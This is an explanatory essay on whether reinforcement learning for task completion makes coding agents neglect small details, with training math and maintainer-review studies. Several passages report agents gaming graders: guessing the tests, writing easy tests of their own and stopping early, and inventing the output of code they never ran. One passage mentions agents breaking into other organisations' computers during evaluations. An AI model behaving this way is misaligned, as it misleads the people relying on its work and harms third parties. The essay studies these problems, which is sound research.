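# Does reinforcement learning for task completion make AI assistants neglect small details?

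## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The companies that make today's AI assistants rely heavily on RL, especially for programming, where the score usually depends on whether the assistant finished the task. Some researchers and engineers suspect that rewarding completion may produce assistants that finish hard jobs but miss the small things a careful person would add unprompted.

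A user might ask an AI coding assistant to add a settings page to a web app, so that people can change their email address and choose which notifications they get. The assistant writes the page, connects it to the database and runs the tests, which pass. The page works, but it feels as if nobody had ever used it. When a person changes their address and presses Save, the address is saved but nothing visible happens, so they press Save again and finally reload the page to check. One label reads "E-mail" and another "Email Address". One switch turns notifications on and the switch below it turns them off.

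"Small details" here means low-stakes features of a product that users notice but the task's grader does not check. Under this definition, a confirmation message after saving stops being a small detail if somebody adds a test for it. Many small details are also implicit requirements, which the user expects and a competent person would infer without being told. For example, people who ask for a settings page rarely specify that it should show when changes have been saved.

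### From raw text to a coding agent

An assistant's training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. All later training is called post-training. In *The Post-training Process OpenAI Used for ChatGPT*, Zhou (2026) credits post-training with making ChatGPT such an improvement over the earlier GPT-3.

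Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written or selected. The next stage is RL from human preferences. Raters compare two answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Anything the raters notice, including tidiness, can affect the score.

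RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the raters with a program. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for software it runs a test suite. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes the standard signal as binary, meaning the finished code either passes all the tests or does not. This signal is cheap because no human has to check the code. The paper also criticises it for giving little guidance on partial solutions or on how the agent handles errors. This kind of signal is a task-completion reward, a score that depends only on whether (or how far) the model finished the stated task.

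A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training. In a common recipe, the model makes several rollouts at the same task, and the training procedure computes each one's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the others. If the task is to build a settings page, two rollouts that both pass the tests get the same score, even if the Save button gives feedback in only one of them. It is not obvious how these equal scores affect the model over a long training run.

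A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit files, run commands and look at the results, repeating these steps until it decides it has finished. Its graders often use hidden tests, which the agent never sees. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used hidden tests when it gave an agent real jobs from two open-source projects. One job asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a string by visible characters, so that a family emoji, which a computer stores as several characters, counts as one. The human who originally did the job had written 26 test cases, including empty strings, negative positions and emoji with different skin tones. Hiding these tests makes cheating harder, because the agent cannot write code that works only for those cases. But all 26 concern the function's form or the value it returns, so an agent could pass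 them without writing any documentation.

### What agents can finish now

Agents have become very good at tests like these. The best-known benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. It gives an agent real issues from open-source projects and then runs tests that the original programmers wrote. By 1 September 2026, the leading system had reached 97.00%, according to Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). Six months earlier, OpenAI had called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Contamination means that the tasks or their solutions have leaked into training data, so the leading system may have solved some of the tasks from memory.

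Scores on private code are much lower. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on ten tasks, in areas such as billing, tax calculation and customer migration, from codebases that the company licensed from real businesses. The best configuration, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 running in the Claude Code tool, scored 38.8%. If the company divided its 640 attempts evenly among its eight configurations, that is 31 successes in 80 attempts. Ten tasks on a company's own benchmark are weak evidence about software in general, but they suggest that "agents can finish anything" is an overstatement.

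Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists some of what the company's newest models did before release. They helped engineers complete software migrations that had been out of reach, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. A model that can do this can obviously write the code for a message that reads "Saved", so lack of ability is a poor explanation if the message is missing.

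The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, described one such missed detail on Anthropic's own website, where a text box loaded twice on every visit for every paying customer. Claude Code generates around 80% of Anthropic's code, and the newsletter assumed that it wrote a good part of the website too. The bug was gone within three days of a public complaint. The newsletter criticized Anthropic because nobody there had tested the site, and did not blame RL.

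### Sutskever's two explanations

The best-known statement of the suspicion comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed why models do very well on hard evaluations but have far less economic effect than their scores suggest, and still make mistakes that seem too basic for systems that capable.

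Sutskever's example came from vibe coding, where a user describes what they want and lets the model write the program. The user reports a bug, and the model replies with a profuse apology and a fix that introduces a second bug. When the user points that one out, the model apologises again, and its new fix brings back the first bug. The model can alternate between the two bugs indefinitely. Sutskever said he was not sure how that was possible.

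He then offered what he called "the more whimsical explanation", that perhaps RL makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". He added that RL might cost models some awareness while increasing it in other respects, and suggested that this could be why they fail at simple jobs. He hedged the suggestion about three times, offered no experiment to support it, and moved straight on to an alternative.

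The alternative concerns the choice of training tasks. In pretraining nobody had to choose, because the answer to "which data?" was "everything". For RL, somebody has to build each environment, a practice task with a grader attached, and from what Sutskever had heard, every company has teams that do nothing else. Those teams want the next model to look good on release day. So, without quite meaning to, they take inspiration from the evaluations. If the models also generalise poorly, carrying little of what they learn over to unfamiliar work, then excellent scores and clumsy everyday performance are what one would expect. Patel put it neatly: "the real reward hacking is the human researchers". (Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.)

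Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One decides to become the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises the proof techniques, and succeeds. The other thinks competitive programming is cool, practises for perhaps 100 hours, and also does really well. Patel said the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever said today's models are like the first student, only more so, because their trainers collect every competition problem and then generate variations.

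The two explanations have different practical implications. If RL itself narrows a model, then more RL should make matters worse even when the tasks are well chosen. If the problem is that training tasks resemble the evaluations too closely, then environments that grade how polished a settings page is should lead to more polished settings pages. Patel raised the option of using such environments, and contrasted it with finding a training method whose lessons carry over from one environment to another. Sutskever seems to favour the generalisation explanation. He said the student analogy was "basically what's going on", which is much firmer than anything he said about single-mindedness.

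### From a returning bug to a silent button

Sutskever was talking about basic mistakes, not product finish. A model that keeps reintroducing a bug has failed at what the user asked for, and an ordinary test can catch this if it is written for the first bug and run again after the second fix. A task-completion reward with decent tests would therefore penalise that behaviour. It would not penalise the silent Save button, because no test checks for it. So Sutskever's example is not evidence that training for task completion makes assistants neglect small details, and if anything it fits that claim badly.

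The settings page example relies on reasoning that is older than the interview. In August 2025, METR was trying to understand why AI tools that did so well on benchmarks had slowed experienced developers down in one of its trials. Because RLVR depends on scores a program can compute, METR hypothesized that AI systems might do better on work a program can score than on work it can't. It gave documentation as an example of the second kind, because it is hard to write a test for whether an explanation is good.

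Others have since come closer to the settings page. In the interview it was Patel who brought up taste, asking why becoming superhuman at coding competitions shouldn't also make a model a more tasteful programmer. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026), a researcher's account of daily use, describes agents that look for the smallest patch that satisfies the current tests when they ought to revisit the design. (Its author also found that with the right supervision and enough iteration they can do a decent job of almost anything.)

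The closest match to this claim is in Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*. While training and evaluating large agents with RL, Fu repeatedly saw the agent guess in its written reasoning which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy tests of its own, pass them and stop. On office-style work, it would estimate roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, hand back something that only just met those expectations, when it could have done considerably better. Fu reports that this tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable, for reasons that are still unclear.

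Even Fu's account differs somewhat from the small-details claim. Fu describes an agent that caters to what it guesses the grader wants, so it would presumably attend to small details if it guessed that the grader cared about them. In the small-details claim, the agent neglects details like the Save button because its reward doesn't depend on them, which calls for a different remedy.

A later essay, *We need to RL less*, makes the strongest version of the argument. It holds that companies now apply so much RL to programming that the models have no slack left, and that an obsession with completing the task displaces everything that isn't rewarded. Its main examples, though, are agents that broke into other organisations' computers during evaluations, which is far more serious than neglecting small details.

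METR provided the reasoning, and Sutskever provided the memorable phrase. Neither extrapolated from there to small details such as confirmation messages and matching labels, and it is unclear who first did.

### Three claims in one

The extrapolation also combines three claims: that the details are missing, that RL made them worse, and that the loss is unavoidable. Someone could accept one and reject the next, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

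Stories about bad websites are not enough to show that the details are missing, because people ship bad websites too. It would help to have people who know what a competent colleague would have included judge a sample of finished agent work next to human work on similar jobs. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) has at least the human comparison. It followed 6,774 pull requests (proposed code changes) that came from agents and that open-source projects had accepted, along with 5,044 from humans in the same projects over the same period. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones. That gap is in the expected direction, but a fix usually means that something was wrong enough for someone to act on. Inconsistent labels can go unfixed for years, so a count of fixes could miss most of what the settings page is about.

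Showing that RL made things worse requires comparing the same model before and after RL, on the same requests, or comparing two training runs that differ only in what the reward covers. Comparing last year's product with this year's isn't enough, because the training data, model size and instructions have also changed, and any of those might be responsible. "Worse" is also ambiguous. If RL doubled the rate at which an agent finishes tasks but didn't change its habits with error messages, users might well experience that as carelessness, because the agent would now finish hard jobs but leave them unpolished, even though RL hadn't made it any less careful.

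Until recently, most argument on this point was qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common during RL. The paper is about misaligned traits, but whether RL makes assistants neglect small details is the same kind of question.

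The claim that the loss is unavoidable is much the hardest of the three to establish. A single good counterexample would refute it, such as an agent that gets RL with a broader reward, keeps its ability to finish tasks, and supplies the details. The best argument for the claim is in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which trains coding agents. The team holds that any automatic check is only a stand-in for what people want, that people's intentions are underspecified to begin with, and that training against the check widens the gap. Even if all of that is true, an agent could still learn to add the Save button's message, because a gap that always exists somewhere need not include that detail. The Qwen Team itself studies a reward for user interfaces that uses a list of written criteria. METR also left the matter open, saying that the shortfall it saw is less likely to be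 a fundamental barrier if language models turn out to be good judges of qualities that no test can measure. Even *We need to RL less* treats the damage as avoidable. It proposes training on easier tasks, which a model passes about once in four tries, and giving up the last few per cent of performance.

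## Why would a reward for finishing push small details aside?

RL does not generally remove details just because they go unrewarded. If two settings pages get the same score, but only one shows a confirmation message after the user clicks Save, the score gives no advantage to the page without the message. For the message to become rarer, attempts that include it generally have to pass less often than attempts that leave it out.

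### How training compares attempts

A popular recipe for comparing a group of rollouts at the same task is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It calculates each rollout's advantage like this:

A = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight rollouts, each earning 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If four pass, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each failing one gets −1. Training then makes everything in the passing rollouts more likely and everything in the failing ones less likely, including variable names, comments and confirmation messages, because the update doesn't distinguish the lines that made the tests pass from those that had no effect on the result.

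If all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, notes that such groups are common. A settings page may be so easy for a strong model that training on it has no effect on details or anything else.

Some variants of the recipe skip the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this step as the important difference between the variants. The division changes the size of an advantage but never its sign, and it matters most on tasks the model has nearly mastered. If seven of eight rollouts pass, the one failure gets an advantage of about −2.6 with the division and about −0.9 without it, so a detail that occasionally breaks a test is penalized more heavily with the division.

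### From advantages to habits

Let f be 1 if a rollout contains some detail and 0 if it doesn't. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected change in how often the detail occurs, after one small training step, is:

change in frequency = learning rate × Cov(f, A)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

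The first assumption is that the model works like a lookup table, with a separately adjustable number for every possible response. The second is that training uses the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) finds that in this case the probability p of each response changes in proportion to p × A. The change in the detail's frequency is therefore proportional to the sum of p × A over all the responses that contain the detail. That sum is the average of f × A, which equals the covariance of f and A because advantages average zero.

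Biologists have long used the same equation to describe natural selection. In the form given in *The Price equation program* (2018), selection changes a trait's average value by the covariance between the trait and fitness, if offspring inherit the trait unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the advantage takes the place of fitness.

When the reward is pass or fail, the covariance between the detail's presence and the reward is positive if rollouts with the detail pass more often than rollouts without it, negative if they pass less often, and zero if they pass equally often. Its sign doesn't depend on whether users like the detail.

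Take the eight rollouts again, and suppose that four of them include the confirmation message.

| Passing rollouts with the message | Failing rollouts with the message | Covariance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Neglect: the message stays as common as it was |
| 1 | 3 | −0.25 | Suppression: the message becomes rarer |
| 3 | 1 | +0.25 | Promotion: the message becomes more common |

In the middle row, the one passing rollout contributes +1 and the three failing ones contribute −3 in total. The sum is −2 over eight rollouts, an average of −0.25.

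These numbers are exaggerated. In the suppression row, rollouts pass 25% of the time with the message and 75% without it, and a confirmation message is very unlikely to lower the pass rate that much. If it lowered the rate by 2.5 percentage points, the covariance would be about −0.0125, a twentieth of the figure in the table. Even an effect that small could add up over a long training run.

Also, with only eight rollouts, a message that has no effect on the tests would still split unevenly between passing and failing rollouts about 49% of the time by chance. These chance differences average out over many tasks, so only a consistent relationship between the detail and passing should change the habit much.

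The covariance is also 0 if the model never adds a confirmation message, because f is then always 0. Even a large reward for the message couldn't make it more common until a rollout included one.

### When a detail hurts, helps or does nothing

A detail will probably be neglected when it takes little effort to add and no test checks it. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* describes the same pattern in how agents work. An agent may call the same tool repeatedly, or try to open a file that doesn't exist, and then recover and pass anyway. Training on test results alone doesn't remove these habits, because they don't necessarily make success less likely. For the same reason, it won't teach an agent to add a message confirming that changes were saved if the message doesn't make success more likely. A model that included this message on half its pages before training would still include it on half afterwards,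 though more of the pages would work.

Training suppresses attention to a detail only when that attention makes the agent less likely to pass. This can happen when the agent has a limited number of turns. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* allowed its agent at most 20 turns when collecting attempts for training, although it allowed 50 in testing. An agent that spends three of its 20 turns making labels consistent has only 17 left to fix the bug that is failing the tests. Extra edits can also break tests. Some tests compare a page with a stored copy of what it should look like, and a new confirmation message would make such a test fail even if every user would welcome the message.

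Training promotes a detail when the care that produces it also helps the agent pass. An agent that reads the neighbouring pages before writing its own will probably pick up the project's usual labels, and it may also find the function that the tests expect it to use. The labels themselves don't have to help with the tests, as long as careful rollouts tend both to have consistent labels and to pass. Sometimes the link is more direct, as in METR's string-cutting task, where the hidden tests included empty strings and so rewarded careful handling of unusual inputs.

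Under this mechanism, RL's effect on a small detail should depend on how the detail relates to the grader. Details that take little effort and don't lower the reward should mostly stay as they were, so RL shouldn't degrade small details across the board.

### An example from defensive code

One programmer's comparison of coding styles shows promotion and suppression in the same piece of code. It used two illustrative versions of a breadth-first search, which finds the shortest distance from some starting points to everywhere else in a network. The first, imitating the original GPT-4, was short and easy to read but broken, because its last line used a variable that didn't exist. The second, imitating newer models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, was several times as long and would almost certainly run.

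Much of the extra length came from checks. The second version removed duplicate starting points and confirmed that each one was in the network. It even handled finding a shorter route to a place it had already reached, which can't happen in this kind of search.

The programmer's explanation was that, during training, newer models have to write code that works the first time. A crash loses the whole reward, while a redundant check barely lowers it. If a check prevents a crash even once in a hundred rollouts, its covariance with the advantage in the formula is slightly positive. The clutter it adds doesn't affect the score, so training doesn't discourage it, and checks become more common while clean code becomes rarer.

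This is a plausible case of RL making an unrewarded quality worse, but the pressure that produced the clutter also produced sensible handling of an empty input, which a careful person would add without being asked. The longer version also began with a detailed explanation of what the function does. No test would reward that, so something besides the test results must account for it. Another user had noticed the opposite in o3, which left out comments and sometimes deleted existing ones. These are anecdotes about different models, and nobody in the discussion had compared one model before and after RL.

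### Where real training departs from the formula

A language model's responses all depend on the same parameters, so making one response more likely changes the probability of many others. For example, in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model using only the parts of its responses with zero or negative advantages. This should have made those responses less likely, but the average probability of its correct and incorrect responses went up.

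Jin and colleagues also tested a closely related formula, which uses a covariance to predict how quickly a model's choices narrow during training. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives one version of it, again assuming the natural gradient. In the experiments, the predicted and actual changes were only weakly correlated. Jin and colleagues suspect that the optimiser explains the mismatch, because real training uses AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.

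Shared parameters can also link habits, so that reinforcing one brings another with it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model with two personas. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then applied RL using only A questions. The model adopted the Alice persona every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

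The formula only describes behaviour on the tasks used in training, so it couldn't have predicted the loss on B from the A questions alone. If a model has something like a hurried manner that suits coding exercises and a patient manner that suits working with people, then rewarding the hurried one on exercises might make the model neglect details everywhere. Whether models have such manners is very uncertain. The researchers created their two personas deliberately and don't expect natural failures to look much like them.

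Their mathematics poses a subtler problem for the idea of harmless neglect. They prove that with ordinary gradient ascent instead of the natural gradient, when two policies both earn the highest reward, the one that starts out more common gains on the other. Suppose a model can produce only four kinds of settings page: passing or failing, with or without a confirmation message. The message starts on 20% of pages and doesn't affect the tests. Their equations imply that by the time training has raised the pass rate from 50% to about 93%, the message appears on only about 8% of pages. With the natural gradient, it would have stayed at 20%.

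So a detail could fade simply because it was uncommon to begin with. In the same calculation, a message that starts out on 80% of pages rises to about 92%. Real models have far more than four possible outputs, so I wouldn't read much into the exact figures, but the calculation shows that training can change how often a detail appears even when the reward doesn't depend on it.

*Spurious Rewards* reports a similar effect in real training, where rewards carrying no useful information still changed how Qwen maths models worked. The share of answers in which the models reasoned by writing code, without running it, rose from 65% to over 90%. The paper attributes this to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can move a probability and that favours behaviour the model already tends towards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over that explanation, in which other researchers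 attribute the accompanying gains in accuracy to quirks of the algorithms and evaluations.

The covariance still seems to be a useful guide when a habit is strongly linked to the reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on long decimal sums with a deliberately broken grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic properly, but when it was "python", the model learned to write code it couldn't run and invent the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with "Certainly" and collapsed to 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct grader.

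The damage rose with the word's advantage multiplied by how often the model used it at the start, which is essentially the covariance. But the broken grader gave the full reward for a single word. A confirmation message has at most a slight effect on passing, so the complications of real training could easily outweigh the predicted effect.

### Workers paid for part of the job

Economists studied a version of this problem long before language models existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. For a fixed fee, the contractor will put in a certain amount of effort and can divide it however the homeowner likes.

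In their model, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time. An hour spent on details is exactly as burdensome to the contractor as an hour spent on speed, so any bonus for speed, however small, would lead the contractor to work only on speed. The job would then be worthless to the homeowner, because the details would get no attention.

That result depends on the two kinds of effort competing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores in basic skills. Rewarding test scores does harm if teaching basic skills makes higher-level thinking harder to teach, but the case for rewarding them gets stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier. This is the same as the distinction between suppression and promotion.

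Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an AI system that optimises only some of the things people care about. They assume limited resources, so the system can't increase everything at once, and prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted item ends up at its lowest possible value. The system keeps reducing the omitted items until they can't go any lower, because each reduction lets it increase the included items a little more.

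Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, people end up arbitrarily badly off. This requires that at least one item omitted from the reward can fall far enough to outweigh all the gains. Small details can't fall that far. At worst, a confirmation message is missing, and a settings page that works without one is still better than a page that doesn't work.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the system leaves the omitted items unchanged and the objective is suitably chosen, every gain on the listed items is a real gain for people. This corresponds to pure neglect, where the model finishes more tasks without becoming less careful.

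Over-optimisation of a proxy means pushing a stand-in measure so hard that the real goal suffers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that true quality typically improves at first and then declines while the measured score keeps rising. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised model does get better at what the measure captures, but the measure doesn't fully match the real goal. Neglect alone could make the quality of an agent's work level off, but it couldn't make it decline.

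*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economists' model to AI agents. Wang and Huang prove that an agent with limited resources, trained against an evaluation that misses some aspects of quality, will put too little effort into those aspects. They present this as inevitable under any training method. "Too little" here means less than in an ideal division of effort, and the theorem doesn't compare the agent's effort before and after training.

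An agent can give details a smaller share of its effort without giving them less effort overall. Suppose it has 10 units of effort and splits them equally between passing tests and details. Training then shifts the split to 80:20, but also makes the agent capable enough to do the equivalent of 25 units of work. It now puts 20 units into tests and 5 into details, as many as before. The split is lopsided, as the theorem requires, but the details are no worse. Wang and Huang also concede that unmeasured qualities can "free-ride" on effort that goes into measured ones, which would reduce the shortfall without removing it.

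### What is scarce for a model?

All three models rely on a limited shared resource. For the contractor, that resource is attention, and whatever goes into speed can't go into details. A language model doesn't get tired or impatient, so it isn't obvious what its limited resource would be.

Wang and Huang's explanation is that computation is always finite. That is true, but a limit forces a trade-off only when the agent reaches it. Writing the line of code that displays "Saved" takes a negligible share of a rollout's computation. If the agent already knows that the page needs the message, limited computation is a poor explanation for leaving it out.

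Noticing that the message is missing can take much more work. The agent may have to start the app, open the page, change an address, press Save and look at the result, and each step can use up a turn. Under a cap of 20 turns, that leaves significantly fewer for the rest of a hard task. The economic models therefore fit best when the agent can discover a missing detail only by using the app and the task already takes most of the available turns. They fit badly when the agent could add the detail out of habit while writing the page.

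Fu observed agents stopping early, which suggests that the limit often isn't what stops an agent. Training might have taught those agents to stop early by penalizing length, or by cutting off long attempts and counting them as failures. Otherwise, they could have kept working but didn't.

One could test this by training copies of the same model with different turn limits, then giving all of them the same generous limit on new tasks. If a shortage of turns during training suppresses details, the copies trained under the tightest limits should leave out the most, mainly details that take several turns to discover. If all the copies leave out the same one-line messages, a shortage of turns isn't the cause.

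## Is work that passes the tests good enough for the people who must use it?

Of the three claims, the one that details are missing is the easiest to check. A researcher can show work that passed its tests to someone who would have to work with it, and ask whether they would accept it. In open-source software that person is a maintainer, who decides which pull requests to merge and looks after the code from then on. Maintainers aren't typical users, and much of what they object to is invisible to anyone who only runs the program. But they care about documentation, error handling and consistency with the rest of the project, which test suites mostly don't check.

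### What reviewers turn down

METR ran a small test of this in August 2025, using 18 issues that had each taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic agent setup, passed the hidden tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's own researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged without changes.

The result of none out of 15 is less bad than it sounds, because 11 of the 15 had failed the tests anyway. Of the four that passed, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing submission, about a third of the time the original job took.

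The failing submissions had similar faults at similar rates. Documentation was a problem in 89% of failing submissions, compared with 75% of passing ones, and formatting was a problem in 73% of failing submissions, compared with 75% of passing ones. If that pattern held, it would suggest neglect rather than suppression. But there were only four passing submissions, so a different result for one of them would change that group's rate by 25 percentage points. The comparison also covers different tasks, whereas training compares attempts at the same task.

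Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR thought better instructions with good examples from the project might have closed some of the gap.

In March 2026 METR published a much larger study, in which four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 issues. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written each one. Of the 296, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The tests rarely did so, since the maintainers would have accepted a failing submission on only one of 27 issues.

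The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the same projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. After the adjustment, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests.

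METR helped the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests and by removing leftover debugging files by hand. But the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a change after a first review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable work, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems.

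The 24 points don't all come from small details either. Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some reasons were poor style or ignoring the project's standards, but others were more basic faults, such as breaking other code or failing to solve the issue.

### A stricter test with newer models

Every model in METR's studies is now out of date. The nearest to a repeat with 2026 models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers created from projects they look after, using marking criteria they wrote themselves. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. The rest cover things like readability. A submission that fails any blocker scores zero, and otherwise its score depends on how many of the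 weighted criteria it meets.

The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

One of the tasks shows how code can pass the tests without being mergeable. A C++ program printed warnings from many places, and the agent had to route them all through a single new helper function. For warnings that ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the helper and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes the helper to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

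A careful colleague would probably have avoided this, and an ordinary test of the output would never catch it. It is also a blocker, so a submission that gets everything else right still scores zero. A score of 34.3% therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the work was useless.

The June scores are becoming outdated. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later revision gives zero to runs in which the model looked up the solution online, and Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. Scores on the harder subsets are also low partly because the tasks were chosen to be hard. Unlike METR, Cognition has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents.

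### Building on an agent's code

Maintainers who accept a change take the risk that it will cause trouble later. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) argues that researchers should measure that trouble directly, because the real harm a coding agent does to a project only appears after the merge.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests how well agents can build on their own code. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues had 15 models write programs and then extend them as the requirements grew. One program begins as a search tool for Python files and, after four changes, covers six programming languages and can correct what it finds. The agents never saw the tests, and they started each new stage with only their own code from the stage before. No model completed every stage of any of the 36 problems. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the 196 stages.

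Separately from the tests, the researchers measured two kinds of untidiness. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as giving a name to a value that the program uses only once. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

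erosion = total mass of functions with complexity above 10 / total mass of all functions

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every "if". Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 16 and four 16-line functions with a complexity of 5 each. The large function has a mass of 160 and each small one has a mass of 20, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67. With sixteen small functions instead of four, erosion would be 160/480, or 0.33.

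Those two results are close to the real averages. Agents' code had a mean erosion of 0.68 and a mean verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 human-written Python projects. Hobby projects scored about the same as famous ones. Erosion increased over time in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human projects. In one run, the main function Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240. It handled seven options with seven near-identical pairs of branches, where a programmer would normally write one helper.

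The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers drew some of the 137 patterns from faults they had already seen in AI-written code, so the measure detects agents' typical faults better than human ones. The agents were also building new programs in at most eight stages, while many of the human projects were mature.

In the standard prompt, the researchers only asked agents to solve the problem and keep track of the software their code depended on. They didn't ask for tidy code, so they tried a second prompt that listed kinds of verbosity and over-engineering to avoid.

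| | Verbosity | Erosion | Stages passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, standard prompt | 0.46 | 0.64 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, quality prompt | 0.31 | 0.42 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 0.33 | 0.51 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4, quality prompt | 0.24 | 0.28 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, standard prompt | 0.32 | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, quality prompt | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| Human projects | 0.19 | 0.34 | n/a |

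With the quality prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human project. So much of the gap reflects how agents write code when nobody asks for quality, which is also what the small-details claim is about. The prompt may have made some code less correct, since GPT-5.5 went from 29 fully correct stages to 18, though GPT-5.3 Codex lost none. Even with the prompt, code generally got worse as the stages went on, and only GPT-5.4's improved from start to finish.

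The prompt worked partly because it named the kinds of faults being measured. A more general instruction had the opposite effect in an experiment by Kadam on short, self-contained programming tasks. When asked for quality in a single call, all four models produced code in which an automated checker found more maintainability issues.

Untidy code may not matter much if it never causes anyone problems. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether it makes later changes harder. They took real issues from four benchmarks, deleted the bodies of the functions involved, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed all the existing tests without already fixing the issue. The agent then tried to fix the issue twice, once starting from the rewrite and once from the original human code.

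In 12 of 16 comparisons, covering four models on four benchmarks, the agent fixed fewer issues when it started from agent code than from human code. The biggest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. One comparison was a tie, and in the other three the agent did better with agent code, although the clearest of those three included only 16 issues. Exactly one of the two attempts succeeded in 454 cases, and in 64% of them it was the attempt that started from human code. If it made no difference who wrote the code, the figure should be about 50%.

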